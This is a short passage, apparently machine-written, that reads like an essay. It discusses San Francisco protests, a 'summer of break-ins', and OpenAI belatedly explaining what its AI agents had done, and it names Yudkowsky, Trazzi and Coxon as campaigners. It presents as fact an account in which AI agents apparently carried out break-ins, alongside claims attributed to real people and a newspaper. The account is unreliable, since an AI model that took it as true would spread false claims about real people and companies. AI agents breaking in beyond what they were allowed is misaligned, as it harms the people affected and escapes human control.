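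Even the break-ins match the timing of the protests only loosely. San Francisco's largest march was on 11 July, and according to Yudkowsky and colleagues, OpenAI did not begin to explain what its agents had done until the end of that month. The marchers may have been responding to layoffs, to earlier news about AI or to Trazzi's growing skill as an organiser. According to the Los Angeles Times, Yudkowsky had tried for years, with little luck, to make the public see the urgency, and Coxon succeeded. But Coxon had the advantage of speaking after a summer of break-ins and of having just left one of the companies concerned. Nobody knows how many people would have marched, or given up, if Yudkowsky had spent those years telling them that their chances were one in three.
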